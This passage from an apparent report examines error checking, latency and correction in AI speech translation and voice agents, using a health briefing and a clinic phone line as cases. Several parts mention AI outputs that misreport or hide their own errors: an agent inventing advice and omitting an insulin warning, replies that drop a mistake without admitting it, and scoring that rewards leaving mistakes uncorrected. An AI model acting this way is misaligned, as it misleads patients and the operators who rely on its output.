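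All three checks depend on an accurate transcript. If the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteenth" as "fifth", the translation will match the transcript and the software will find no error. A second recogniser from another company could produce a transcript for comparison, although bad sound might cause errors in both. For the prepared part of the briefing, the department can do better by giving the software the official's script. The checks are even less reliable with a single speech-to-speech model, because its transcript may not match what it translated.

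The figure and name checks would have missed all three critical errors in the Romanian courtroom sentence. The negation check might have flagged the "not" in "considered not guilty", but it would not have identified the legal problem. Such checks are useful for a briefing full of doses and dates, where a few items carry most of the risk, but they would help much less in a trial.

On the clinic's phone line, the software can compare the numbers, listed names and negations in the agent's answer with those in the passage it is drawing on. This would catch the wrong fasting time but miss the invented permission to drink black coffee, which contains none of these. Catching the missing insulin warning requires a separate rule that any answer telling a caller to fast must also mention insulin. If the warning is missing, the agent can still add it before it finishes speaking.

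### What the delay costs

Even a two-second delay is long in a telephone conversation. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) breaks down a typical agent's response time: about 400 milliseconds to recognise the caller's speech, 800 to write the answer and 400 to start the voice, or 1.6 seconds in total. If the agent starts speaking as soon as it has its first sentence, the wait falls to about 0.9 seconds. A two-second buffer would raise that to 2.9 seconds, and the caller might well start talking again.

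A fast software check adds little delay by comparison. The synthesiser needs a full sentence, so the agent already collects words until it has one, and a check can run at that point. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds, which would lengthen the caller's wait by 4%. Later sentences are ready while the first is still playing, so checking them adds no delay.

Slower checks leave a silence that the agent needs to fill. When the agent in *X-Talk* (2025) has to look something up, it says a short phrase such as "Let me check this for you". The clinic's agent could do the same while software compares its answer with the leaflet.

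X-Talk also pauses its own voice as soon as it detects the caller speaking, then checks whether the caller meant to interrupt, and carries on if not. A clinic could handle alarms the same way, pausing its agent at the first alarm and letting it continue if a slower check finds nothing wrong. FreoStream instead keeps going during the second check. That makes for smoother speech, but for medical instructions a short pause is better than risking that the caller hears a wrong dose.

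Interpreted conversation is in between. A two-second buffer would double the delay of Google's model and bring back the lag that forced people to take turns. When a reporter's question and the official's answer both pass through the system, the buffer would add four seconds to every exchange.

A one-way broadcast can tolerate a much longer delay. If the health department streams the official's statement, it can delay the picture along with the sound, as the Flemish broadcaster did, and viewers will see nothing odd. Seven seconds would be enough for the software checks and for a quick supervisor. A delay that long works less well for people in the room, because they would see the official point to a chart several seconds before hearing about it.

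For questions about doses, the department would do better to keep the long buffer it uses for the statement, even though reporters would have to wait. Ding's results suggest that the translation is likely to be at its worst in unscripted answers, so switching to a short buffer for questions would reduce the audience's protection when it is most needed.

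## How human interpreters notice and repair their own errors

An interpreter has no seven-second delay in which to catch errors before the audience hears them. If she says "the fifth of March" when the official said "the fifteenth", she has to notice the mistake herself, usually while the official is already on the next sentence. Professional codes require her to correct any error she discovers. Researchers call an unprompted correction of this kind a self-repair.

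An interpreter who wrongly says "the fifth" may have understood the date but said the wrong word, or she may have misheard it. The audience hears the same words either way, but she is much more likely to catch a slip of the tongue than a mishearing.

### The inner check and the outer check

The psychologist Willem Levelt gave the best-known account of how people catch their own mistakes. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983), he analysed recordings of 53 Dutch speakers, who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The speakers made 959 repairs, about one for every three descriptions.

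Levelt argues that speakers can't observe themselves choosing words and building sentences, only the result, which they understand the same way they understand other people's speech. They can check it at two points. In the inner check, just before they speak, they perceive the planned words as inner speech, work out what those words mean, and compare that with what they intended to say. In the outer check, they make the same comparison after hearing themselves say the words.

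The speed of some repairs is good evidence for an inner check. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, estimate that a speaker needs 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear an error, recognise it and stop. But in one experiment they review, many speakers broke off only about 140 milliseconds after the error began. Another cluster of interruptions came roughly half a second later, about when the outer check should work.

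Other findings fit Levelt's account less well. When experimenters drowned out speakers' voices with loud noise, the speakers caught just as many of the late errors, so they can't have been relying on hearing themselves. A patient who had lost the ability to understand speech still corrected many of the wrong sounds in her own, though she ignored her errors of meaning. Gauvin and Hartsuiker therefore prefer a model in which speakers detect conflict, such as two words competing for the same place in a sentence. Neither theory predicts that the interpreter who misheard the date will catch her mistake, because she intends to say "fifth" and no other word competes with it.

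### Interrupting, signalling and correcting

A repair usually has three phases. One of Levelt's speakers said, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The speaker noticed that "left" was wrong and stopped three syllables later. The speaker then said "uh", an editing term, which is a word or sound that marks the trouble, and went back to "from" and replaced "left" with "pink".

Levelt found that speakers generally stop as soon as they notice a problem, although they tend to finish a word that isn't itself wrong. Blackmer and Mitton, who disagree with Levelt about the timing, measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (1991). Many callers began the correction so soon after stopping that they must have planned it while still talking. If interpreters do the same, planning a repair takes up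 some of their attention before the audience hears any sign of it.

Only 42% of the repairs in Levelt's recordings corrected an error, and nearly all of those replaced a wrong word. Another 30% were appropriateness repairs, in which the speaker replaced or expanded a correct phrase to make it clearer or more exact, as in "a blue spot, a blue disc". In 1% of repairs, the speaker dropped the message and started a different one.

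A further 25% were covert repairs, in which the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing. Someone who says "Then right, uh, grey" may have caught a wrong colour during the inner check, or may have suspected an error where there was none. Levelt considers it almost impossible to tell which, so an auditor can't treat every "uh" in an interpretation as a narrowly avoided mistake.

Speakers often signal that they are correcting an error. They used an editing term in 62% of error repairs but in only 28% of appropriateness repairs. They also broke off partway through the faulty word in 23% of error repairs, compared with 7% of appropriateness repairs. Levelt thinks this tells the listener that the word is wrong. Levelt and Cutler (1983) write in *Prosodic marking in speech repair* that the listener needs to know that something was wrong, where it was, and how to fix it, and that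 a change of intonation can help with this.

Levelt also measured how many errors people miss. He checked every colour word against the pattern and found 218 wrong colours that the speakers had corrected and 254 that they hadn't, a detection rate of 46%. They corrected about 57% of wrong colours at the end of a phrase but as few as 15% of those earlier in a phrase. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite somewhat higher rates from another collection of speech errors, in which speakers corrected 50 to 63% of wrong words and 70 to 80% of wrong sounds.

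These people were describing simple patterns or talking normally, and they still missed many of their wrong words. Levelt notes that a speaker may sometimes have misperceived the colour. A speaker who saw a black dot as red would have said what they intended and had nothing to correct.

### Listening, remembering and speaking at once

Simultaneous interpreters have much less attention to spare for monitoring. Şener Erkırtay (2025), in *Self-repair and motivation in legal and medical simultaneous interpreting*, uses a model by Daniel Gile to explain why. Gile's Effort Model divides simultaneous interpreting (SI) into four kinds of mental work:

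SI = L + M + P + C

L is listening to the speaker and analysing what they mean. M is holding it in memory until the interpreter can say it, P is producing the interpretation, and C is coordinating the other three. The equation, which isn't meant for calculation, expresses the idea that all four draw on one limited supply of attention, so more effort on one leaves less for the others.

Suppose the interpreter at the health briefing says, "the fifth, sorry, the fifteenth of March". The repair adds three words, which take about 1.4 seconds at 130 words a minute. Meanwhile the official says about three more words, which the interpreter has to remember while she finishes the correction and listens to what comes next. If that takes more attention than she has, she will lose some of what the official says. The audience then gets the right date but may miss, say, the age group in the next sentence,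 and that omission may be a more serious error than the wrong date.

Monitoring takes attention even when the interpreter repairs nothing. One student in Şener Erkırtay's study reported that checking the interpretation's accuracy while listening added to the load and could lead to hesitation and confusion. Another, who tended to start sentences too early for fear of falling behind, wrote, "I also forget how I've started rendering in the first place."

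An interpreter may do better to leave a small error alone. Şener Erkırtay describes a classification by Dailidėnaitė that includes choosing not to repair an error and delaying the repair until the interpreter has capacity for it. It would be sensible to leave a wrong grammatical article uncorrected, but correcting a wrong date late is much better than not correcting it at all.

### What recordings of interpreters show

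Professional interpreters often correct themselves. Fellus (2005), in *Self-Corrections in Simultaneous Interpretation*, studied nine professionals working between Hebrew and English on 16 occasions. They corrected themselves 758 times in 690 minutes, about 1.1 times a minute. At that rate, the hour-long briefing would contain about 66 self-corrections, roughly one for every five segments. Fellus counted only corrections, so the figure excludes errors the interpreters missed.

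Christelle Petite recorded eight professionals interpreting from English into French or German at four international conferences. As Şener Erkırtay explains, Petite distinguished between two kinds of repair. Interpreters make some repairs to clarify their wording for the audience, and others because something the speaker says makes them realise that they have departed from the original. For example, if the speaker mentions "the fifteenth" again, an interpreter who first understood "the fifth" has a second chance to notice her mistake.

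In *Variation in non-fluencies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting vs. non-interpreted English*, Dayter (2020) compared speakers with interpreters in about 130,000 words of English from United Nations events and news broadcasts. Some of it was original speech and some was interpreted from Russian. The table shows Dayter's results beside Levelt's and Petite's.

| Type of repair | Levelt: Dutch speakers | Petite: interpreters | Dayter: English speakers | Dayter: interpreters into English |
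|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | 42% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| Making a phrase more apt | 30% | 28% | 39% | 24% |
| Changing the message | 1% | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Covert, or made partway through a word | 25% | 29% | 13% | 18% |

The last row is only a loose comparison, since Levelt counted covert repairs and Dayter counted repairs made partway through a word. Dayter's speakers and interpreters differ statistically significantly only in appropriateness repairs. Dayter's explanation is that speakers can refine their own message, while interpreters don't have the authority to refine somebody else's. The two groups of interpreters also differ, perhaps because some prefer a lean, fluent delivery and others correct and explain more.

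Dayter's interpreters made more audible slips than the speakers did (0.84 per 100 words compared with 0.34), and they also made more repairs. But interpreters working from English into Hungarian showed far fewer signs of self-monitoring than are found in ordinary Hungarian speech. Professionals and trainees differed, but individuals also varied considerably, so a typical repair rate for interpreters would be hard to set.

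Dayter also found that interpreters repaired 94% of their audible slips and speakers 95%. These rates are not comparable with Levelt's 46%, because the two studies counted different kinds of error. Dayter's slips were mostly broken-off or mispronounced words, drawn-out sounds and false starts, which anyone can hear without knowing the original. Levelt found errors by comparing each colour word with the pattern. If an interpreter fluently but wrongly said "the fifth of March", Dayter's count would not include the error.

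The interpreters didn't usually announce a correction either. Dayter found only one repair with an expression such as "sorry" in all the interpreted English, and only two in the original speeches. In recordings from the European Parliament, by contrast, 22% to 37% of the broken-off words in English came with an editing term. A listener who hears "the fifth, the fifteenth of March" without an editing term may wonder whether the official gave two dates.

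### Do more repairs mean worse interpreting?

Şener Erkırtay's study helps test whether a supervisor who doesn't know the speaker's language could judge an interpreter by counting repairs. Seven final-year students interpreted two speeches from English into Turkish, one about healthy eating and the other about human rights and the war in Ukraine. Şener Erkırtay read both aloud at a similar speed and gave the students translations of the difficult terms. Afterwards, the students rated the difficulty of each speech and their satisfaction with their own performance.

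| | Legal speech | Medical speech |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions | 76 | 34 |
| Restarts | 30 | 16 |
| Replacements | 18 | 27 |
| Rephrasings | 10 | 5 |
| **All repairs** | **134** | **82** |
| Average difficulty (5 = very difficult) | 3.29 | 4.43 |
| Average satisfaction (5 = completely satisfied) | 2.57 | 1.29 |

The students made more repairs in the speech they found easier and thought they had interpreted better. Repetitions accounted for 42 of the 52 extra repairs, and the students repeated themselves for various reasons, in one case to gain time. Replacements, in which a student corrects a wrong word, sound or piece of grammar, were more common in the harder speech. A supervisor who counted only replacements would have ranked the two speeches as the students did.

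The study is too small to establish a general rule. Nobody scored the interpretations for accuracy, so the ratings show only how the students felt about their work. The students all interpreted the medical speech first, and tiredness may have caused some of the repetitions in the legal one. But the results are a good reason not to measure quality by the total number of repairs.

The number of repairs can also mislead as a measure of accuracy, because interpreters can repair only the errors they notice. If two interpreters each make 20 errors, and one repairs 15 while the other repairs 5, the first will sound less sure of herself but leave the audience with a third as many uncorrected errors. Magnifico and Defrancq, in *Self-repair as a norm-related strategy in simultaneous interpreting* (2019), treat repair as a sign that the interpreter is following professional norms. They expected interpreters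 who complied more closely with norms to repair more.

The same objection applies to a machine, since an AI voice that never corrects itself may be making no errors or noticing none.

### When the interpreter has misunderstood

Zhao, Cai and Dong (2023), in *Speech errors in consecutive interpreting*, counted the errors of 53 Chinese students who took notes on a ten-minute English speech about computer technology and interpreted it in consecutive mode. The most common errors were conceptual, meaning that the student had misunderstood the original. These occurred 9.4 times per 1,000 Chinese characters, or about 24 times in an interpretation of average length. The students also made 7.2 wrong word choices, 5.5 grammar errors and 0.4 mispronunciations per 1,000 characters.

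In one example, the speaker complained that devices "start getting fatter and fatter and fatter", but the student interpreter told the audience that the devices' features would become more and more diverse. That is a natural thing to say about computers, so neither the student nor a listener would have any reason to question it.

Zhao and Lin (2025), in *The roles of language proficiency, working memory, and anxiety*, found that student interpreters were good at detecting and repairing errors in words, grammar and sounds but struggled with conceptual errors. Students with better working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, corrected more of their conceptual errors. Anxiety made these errors harder to repair.

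These students were also working in consecutive mode, so they didn't have to listen to new speech while checking their own. A simultaneous interpreter does, and probably finds misunderstandings at least as hard to catch. But the students struggled even without that burden, so a shortage of attention can't be the whole explanation. Levelt's account explains the rest. An interpreter compares her words with what she believes the speaker said, so if she wrongly believes the official said "fifth", then "the fifth" passes both the inner and the outer check.

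Professionals probably do better than these students. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Shen and Liang in which professionals were more aware than students of errors in meaning and grammar, and more likely to correct them. An experienced interpreter may also know enough about the subject to doubt what she heard. If she knows that the clinics don't open until the tenth of March, she will suspect that "the fifth" is wrong.

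An interpreter can repair the wording of a sentence and still leave a factual error in it, as happened with one sentence from Şener Erkırtay's legal speech. The speaker named Spain and Portugal as former authoritarian states that had joined the Council of Europe. The student interpreter began one Turkish word for "almost", broke off, and replaced it with another, but a moment later said "Spain and Italy" and did not correct it. We can't tell from the recording whether the student misheard "Portugal" or said the wrong country, but either way the audience received false information.

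When an interpreter misunderstands the speaker, only someone who heard the original and didn't share the misunderstanding can find the error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own, which suggests that a second listener could help. An interpreter's booth partner can often do this, but an AI system has a second listener only if the operator provides one.

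Asking the same AI system to reread its translation is a weaker safeguard. It might find an invented word or a broken sentence but, like the figure check, it can't catch a date that the speech recogniser misheard. An auditor who checks the output afterwards should therefore work from a recording of the official, not the system's transcript.

Software could also imitate the repairs that Petite's interpreters made after hearing more from the speaker. It could store each date and dose in the transcript and flag any later mention that didn't match. This would need testing, since a briefing may correctly include several different dates. It would also work only if the official repeated the figure and the recogniser got it right the second time.

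On the clinic's phone line, the caller can be the second listener. Before answering, the agent could repeat the name of the blood test and ask the caller to confirm it. The caller may not know how long to fast, but probably knows which test the doctor ordered.

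## Correcting output that has already been delivered

If an error such as a wrong date gets past every check, someone has to correct it for the people who received it. Text on a screen can be corrected within a second or two, often before anyone has noticed a problem. A spoken correction has to be announced, and the output falls behind during the announcement. Once the session is over, the operator also has to find the audience.

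### Captions that rewrite themselves

Self-correcting captions usually work by re-translation. Each time more speech arrives, the system translates the whole sentence so far from scratch and replaces the text on the screen. *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) gives a German example in which the verb meaning "slow" comes last, so the system has to guess it in the earlier English versions.

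| Latest German word | Caption on the screen | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Neue | New | – |
| Arzneimittel | New Medicines | 0 |
| könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| Lungen- | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| und | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
| Eierstockkrebs | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| verlangsamen | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

To count the erased words, the researchers find the first word of the old caption that changed, then count it and everything after it. They divide the total by the length of the final caption:

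normalised erasure = words erased over all updates ÷ words in the final caption

Here viewers saw 13 words disappear and 8 stay, a ratio of 1.625. Arivazhagan and colleagues treated anything below 0.2 as a low rate of revision. Even at 0.2, viewers of the hour-long health briefing would see 1,560 words disappear, or 26 a minute.

The measure doesn't account for meaning. In the last row only "be" changed, to "slow", but the four words after it count as well. Swapping "may" for "could" counted as three words but gave viewers almost no new information. Replacing "fifth" with "fifteenth" at the end of a caption would count as one word, even though it might stop somebody from having a vaccine too early.

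### Flicker, lag and accuracy

Viewers see these revisions as flicker. Google Research's *Modeling and improving text stability in live captions* (2023) describes the resulting distraction, fatigue and difficulty following the conversation, and reports a study of 123 viewers. *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Spoken Language Translation* (2020) explains the tradeoff in reducing flicker. A system that translates early and makes a mistake must either fix it, which adds flicker, or keep it, which lowers quality. Waiting avoids both problems but adds lag. The paper leaves the balance between flicker, quality and lag to whoever deploys the system, and suggests that only user testing can settle it.

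Two techniques became standard around 2020. One hides the last few words of a caption until the sentence is complete, because the end changes most. The other biases each new translation towards the text already on the screen, which stops the system from switching back and forth between equally good wordings. Google (2021) described both for Google Translate, and *ReSCUE* (2026) still uses them for translating sign language. *ReSCUE* gives the model's word probabilities a weight of 1 − β and the previous caption a weight of β. At β = 0 the previous caption has no influence, and at β = 1 the system never changes a word it has shown. A strong bias could keep a wrong date on the screen, because it applies whether or not the old text was right.

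Systems that never revise their output are called append-only. *Simulstream* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with systems that do revise, using recorded TED talks in eight language pairs and two translation models, each at several settings.

| Model and method | Quality (COMET) | Lag in seconds | Normalised erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary, re-translation | 78.5–79.9 | 2.5–3.9 | 0.58–1.13 |
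| Canary, append-only | 73.7–74.5 | 2.9–3.5 | 0 |
| Seamless, re-translation | 71.7–74.7 | 2.4–4.3 | 0.86–1.34 |
| Seamless, append-only | 75.9–77.0 | 2.0–2.8 | 0 |

Revising helped Canary and hurt the other model. The benefit for Canary may depend on how the engineers set it up, because *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) also used Canary and got the opposite result. In translation from English into German, its append-only system beat re-translation by more than 8 points on BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation.

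Gaido and colleagues scored only the final text. If a caption showed "the fifth of March" for three seconds and then changed to "the fifteenth", it received a full score, although some viewers would have read the wrong date and looked away before the correction. An operator therefore can't learn from these scores how many false statements viewers saw.

In *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a newer method, training a model to erase less of its own text. The model replaces its caption every two seconds. They first rewarded it for the useful text visible at each moment. Its translations stayed good, but it erased 4.5 words for every word it kept, because text was rewarded even if it was later erased. They then rewarded only text that survived every later revision. Erasure fell to 0.94 words per word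 kept, from 1.11 before either kind of training, and the average lag fell from 3.42 to 3.05 seconds. They counted a word as delivered when it stopped changing rather than when it first appeared, which is a fairer measure for readers.

An append-only system in the same tests had an average lag of 2.26 seconds, but its COMET score was 80.7, against 85.4 for the system that revised its output. The revising system still flickered a lot. At its flicker rate of 0.94, the briefing's captions would erase about 7,300 words in an hour.

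*Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Live Translation* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues at Zoom, 2025) reduces the computation needed for re-translation by using the last caption as a draft and continuing from there. This cuts flicker, and in tests on text it made translation up to 1.7 times as fast.

A buyer should ask for separate stability and accuracy scores. According to DeepL's *The hidden cost of caption churn in multilingual meetings*, Slator compared meeting captions by counting how often the text changed, then combined stability and translation quality into one score out of 100. A product can raise a combined score like this by leaving mistakes uncorrected, since each correction changes the text.

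Re-translation also can't correct a date that the speech recogniser keeps getting wrong. It can fix a recognition error only if the recogniser revises its transcript, and some developers now want to prevent such revisions. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) presents a recogniser that never revises a word after releasing it, because other software may already have translated it or acted on it. Its developers treat stability as separate from accuracy, so a word that can't be revised may still be wrong.

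For the briefing, the health department could let captions change freely until a sentence is complete. After that, a new line beginning "Correction" would reach more viewers than a silent change to an earlier line. The department would need to test this proposal on viewers.

### Speech that corrects itself

When one translation feeds both the captions and a synthetic voice, the captions may change to "the fifteenth" after the voice has already said "the fifth". Only a spoken correction will reach people who are just listening.

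Some experimental voice agents can correct themselves aloud. *KAME* (Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Japanese company Sakana AI. A fast speech model starts answering at once, often before the question has ended, while a slower, more knowledgeable language model works on a better answer and keeps sending the speech model new versions. Kuroki and colleagues noticed that the speech model can change its answer partway through when a new version contradicts what it has said, but they didn't count how often it did so or how often it should have.

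*RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) uses a fast model to draft the first five words of a reply, which take about two seconds to say. A small checking model then decides whether to release them. If it does, a stronger language model writes the rest. The stronger model is instructed that the opening "cannot be taken back" and that it should repair any error with a phrase such as "wait, I mean".

In 2,000 tests with recorded human speech, about 350 openings were bad. The checker stopped 274 and let 76 through. The stronger model still produced an acceptable reply after 48 of those 76 (63%). An AI judge decided what was acceptable, and a reply could pass by changing direction smoothly without admitting a mistake. Nobody tested whether listeners understood the corrections. Mai and Liang warn against using the system for medical or legal conversations without further safeguards, since callers may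 hear an error before the correction.

The check before release dealt with far more bad openings than the repair did. A stricter setting would have stopped 98.6% of the bad openings but sent 77% of all replies down the slower route. A clinic should probably accept that delay.

Both systems can correct a fast model only because a better model is working behind it. Neither system has a way to correct the better model, and neither translates.

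A system can also let its audience correct it. *DuplexAct* (2026), a set of tests for speech models, includes cases where the user interrupts with a correction and the model has to revise the rest of its answer. Such corrections help only when the user already knows the right answer.

An operator shouldn't expect a model to speak up about an error unprompted. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, played monologues to five families of models that can listen and talk at once. The models responded far more reliably to being addressed, or to silence, than to a false statement or a hazard in the monologue. A model might respond differently to its own false statements than to other people's, but nothing in the results suggests that it would.

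At the briefing, a separate checker or a supervisor should trigger the correction, and the voice should read out prepared wording. This should open with "Translation correction" rather than "sorry", which listeners might take as an apology from the official.

### When a correction is worth the interruption

Suppose the official says a child's dose of a medicine is five millilitres, but the AI voice says fifteen. The correction could be "Translation correction: the dose is five millilitres, not fifteen." Those nine words take about four seconds at 130 words a minute. Meanwhile the official says another nine words, which the system must drop or deliver late.

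The correction is worth making if the harm it should prevent is greater than the harm it may do:

p × B > (1 − p) × W + L

Here p is the probability that the alarm is right, and B is the harm prevented if it is. W is the harm done if the alarm is wrong and the correction replaces the right dose with a wrong one. L is the harm from whatever the audience loses or receives late.

Suppose 400 parents are listening and one in 100 would act on the wrong dose, so four children would get too much medicine. If the correction persuades half of those parents, it prevents two overdoses, so B is 2. Assume that a false correction would do as much harm, so W is also 2. If there is a one in 50 chance that the nine lost words contain a warning as important as the dose, L is 0.08. With an alarm that is right 80% of the time, the correction should prevent 1.6 overdoses and cause the equivalent of 0.48, so the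 system should interrupt.

If the alarm were right only half the time, the correction would do slightly more harm than good. The voice could instead say, "Please check the dose in the printed guidance." That advice is sound whether or not the alarm is right, so W is close to zero. It will persuade fewer people, so let B be one overdose. With these figures, the advice is the better choice when the alarm has an 8% to 67% chance of being right, and the full correction is better above 67%. But listeners would learn to ignore the advice if they heard it too often.

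A wrong grammatical ending fails the test immediately, because B is almost zero.

The system can reduce L by delaying the nine words instead of dropping them. If the voice then speaks 10% faster than the official, it catches up in about 42 seconds. It can also wait for the official to pause, as long as the session isn't about to end. Nobody can estimate these quantities during the briefing, so the department should decide beforehand which errors justify an interruption. Errors in doses, ages and dates are the obvious ones, and the voice could correct them at the end of its current sentence.

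On the clinic's phone line, no speaker is waiting to be translated, so L is tiny and the agent should correct any error that could matter to the caller. But a spoken correction can't always undo an action the agent has already taken. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) tests an agent that starts looking things up while the user is still talking. In 70.6% of recordings where users changed their request, the agent had sent a corrected request to its tools before the user finished speaking. In a shopping example, however, a corrected search couldn't undo an earlier change to the cart. The clinic's agent can safely look up appointments early, but it should wait for the caller to confirm before it books or cancels one.

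### Whether people believe the correction

The assumption that half the parents would accept the correction is a guess, but psychologists have studied how well corrections work in general. In an experiment published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained the fire, even though they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation. Readers mentioned the paint or the gas less when the correction came with another cause for the fire.

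A wrong dose should be easier to correct than a wrong cause for a fire, because the correction gives listeners a new number to replace the old one. Errors are harder to correct when listeners have already used them to understand what came next. If captions have made an American recession sound British, viewers may have misunderstood several later sentences, and adding "the US" afterwards won't necessarily fix that.

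A correction should probably mention the mistake. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2017 that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it, although some psychologists had worried that repetition would make the claim more familiar and so more believable. Repeating the mistake, as in "The dose is five millilitres, not fifteen", also helps a distracted listener know which number to forget.

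The closest evidence on timing is a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues. They labelled news headlines true or false before, while or just after people read them, then tested them a week later. Labels shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown with the headline and 5.7% for labels shown before it. This is encouraging for corrections that come a few seconds late, but the experiment did not test corrections that arrive three days later, when a parent may already have given the medicine. All of these experiments also used written text, and a listener with a child on her lap may miss four seconds of speech.

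### A broadcaster that switched off its captions

Broadcasters routinely correct mistakes on air. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, live programmes should admit a factual error frankly once they can correct it, ideally saying what was wrong as well as what is right. A presenter can do that in a sentence, but automatic captions have no presenter to make the correction.

In February 2025 this became a problem for NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which streamed its English-language international channel live with AI subtitles in other languages. According to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), the service generated English subtitles from the audio and then translated them with Google's AI. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022) lists the languages, which by then included Chinese, Korean and Spanish.

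On 10 February, the channel reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. An NHK employee noticed that some Chinese subtitles used China's name for them, the Diaoyu Islands. One subtitle read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

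NHK ended the service in all nine languages that day and announced the decision on the Wednesday. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the translations had proved unstable and that the service was "not an appropriate service for NHK". He also said NHK urgently needed to develop its own AI translation system.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the subtitles carried a notice that they were automatic translations and might not be complete. That didn't protect NHK, because viewers can't tell from a general notice which words are wrong, and such a notice doesn't make a public broadcaster less responsible for what appears under its news.

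Most Chinese readers would have known which islands the subtitles meant, so an auditor who looked only at meaning might have deducted nothing, even though the name was the whole problem for NHK. Checking the subtitles against a list of approved names before release could have caught it, and would have been a much smaller change than closing nine services.

Ending the service stopped further errors but did not correct the earlier ones for people who had already read the subtitles. Inaba was speaking at a press conference in Japan, so a viewer who had relied on the Chinese text would have had to come across the news somewhere else.

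### Correcting the record

Courts have to correct interpreting errors in a way that later readers can trust. An American court interpreter who catches her own mistake normally speaks of herself in the third person, as in "the interpreter wishes to correct", so that the record doesn't attribute the correction to the witness. If she or a lawyer finds the error later, they raise it with the judge, who decides what to do about the record. The written record usually contains only the English, so without a sound recording nobody can check what the witness originally said.

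The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which closed in 2017, heard many witnesses in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian and kept its transcripts in English and French. When an interpreter corrected herself, the English transcript often shows the words "interpreter's correction" followed by the new version. When a lawyer disputed a passage, the tribunal could ask its language service to listen to the recording and report what the witness had said, so the answer did not depend on anyone's memory.

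The health department can treat its transcript the same way. It should keep the official's audio, leave the wrong dose visible in the transcript, and add the right one with the time of the correction. If it quietly replaced "fifteen" with "five", a parent who remembered hearing "fifteen" might read the transcript and think she had misheard. She would then have no reason to warn the friend she had told.

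Copies need correcting too. The department may have posted a recording with the faulty voice track, sent a summary to clinics, or given the transcript to a chatbot that answers questions from the public. In a hospital, a wrong interpretation may already be in a clinical note that software wrote during the visit, and correcting the transcript won't change the note.

### Finding the people who heard it

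A correction during the session reaches only those who are still listening. Suppose a supervisor discovers the wrong dose twenty minutes after the voice said it, and 90 of the 400 listeners have left. If those 90 used an app, the department may be able to message their phones. If they borrowed earphones at the door, the department probably doesn't know who they were. For a public web stream, it can only put a notice on the same page and attach one to the recording.

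Other people get the error second-hand. The department should contact reporters first, because one article can spread a wrong dose to thousands of readers who never heard the briefing. It usually has the reporters' names from accreditation. It should also publish each correction in the language that contained the error, because an English notice about a mistake in the Romanian output will miss most of the people it is meant for.

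To send a correction only to the listeners who heard the faulty segment, an operator needs to record which language channel each listener used, when they joined and left, and how to reach them. This spares everyone else a confusing message about a mistake they never heard. The operator should tell listeners why it wants their details and when it will delete them. Some will refuse to give them, particularly at events about immigration or health, and the operator will not be able to send them corrections.

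The clinic has an easier job, because its phone system already logs the caller's number and the time. For each call, it should also store the agent's answer and the name and date of the test. If an auditor finds that the agent told 30 callers to fast for ten hours instead of twelve, the clinic can start by ringing those whose tests are the next morning. Families share phones, so a voicemail should ask the patient to call back about their instructions without naming the test.

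## Telling listeners and supervisors how reliable the output is

An operator can correct only the errors that somebody has found. For the rest, it can at best warn people that a particular sentence may be wrong. A confidence signal is anything that carries such a warning, such as a mark on a caption or a light on a supervisor's screen. Human interpreters mostly deal with their doubts without telling the audience.

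### What interpreters do when they are unsure

Suppose the official at the health briefing says that 168,400 people have had their first dose, and the interpreter doesn't catch the whole number. If she caught its rough size, she can say "about 170,000". If she didn't, she can say "many people", leave the figure out, or tell listeners that she didn't hear it. If she hears the speaker clearly but doubts the claim, she can add "according to the speaker" so that listeners don't mistake an absurd figure for an interpreting error.

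*'Lost' in interpreting and 'found' in translation* (Kajzer-Wietrzny, Ivaska and Ferraresi, 2021) compares the numbers in European Parliament speeches with what the interpreters said. It accepts "in the nineties" as a good approximation of 1995, but counts "150 thousand" for 170 thousand as wrong. Its figures for the English speeches work out as follows.

| What happened to the number | Into French | Into Italian |
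|---|---|---|
| Exact | 69% | 68% |
| Good approximation | 2% | 4% |
| Omitted | 23% | 22% |
| Wrong | 6% | 5% |

The interpreters dropped about four numbers for every one they got wrong. Kajzer-Wietrzny and colleagues suspect that the interpreters left out some numbers deliberately, to save effort, but didn't notice the ones they got wrong, though a recording can't confirm this. Either way, listeners often had no sign that a figure was missing.

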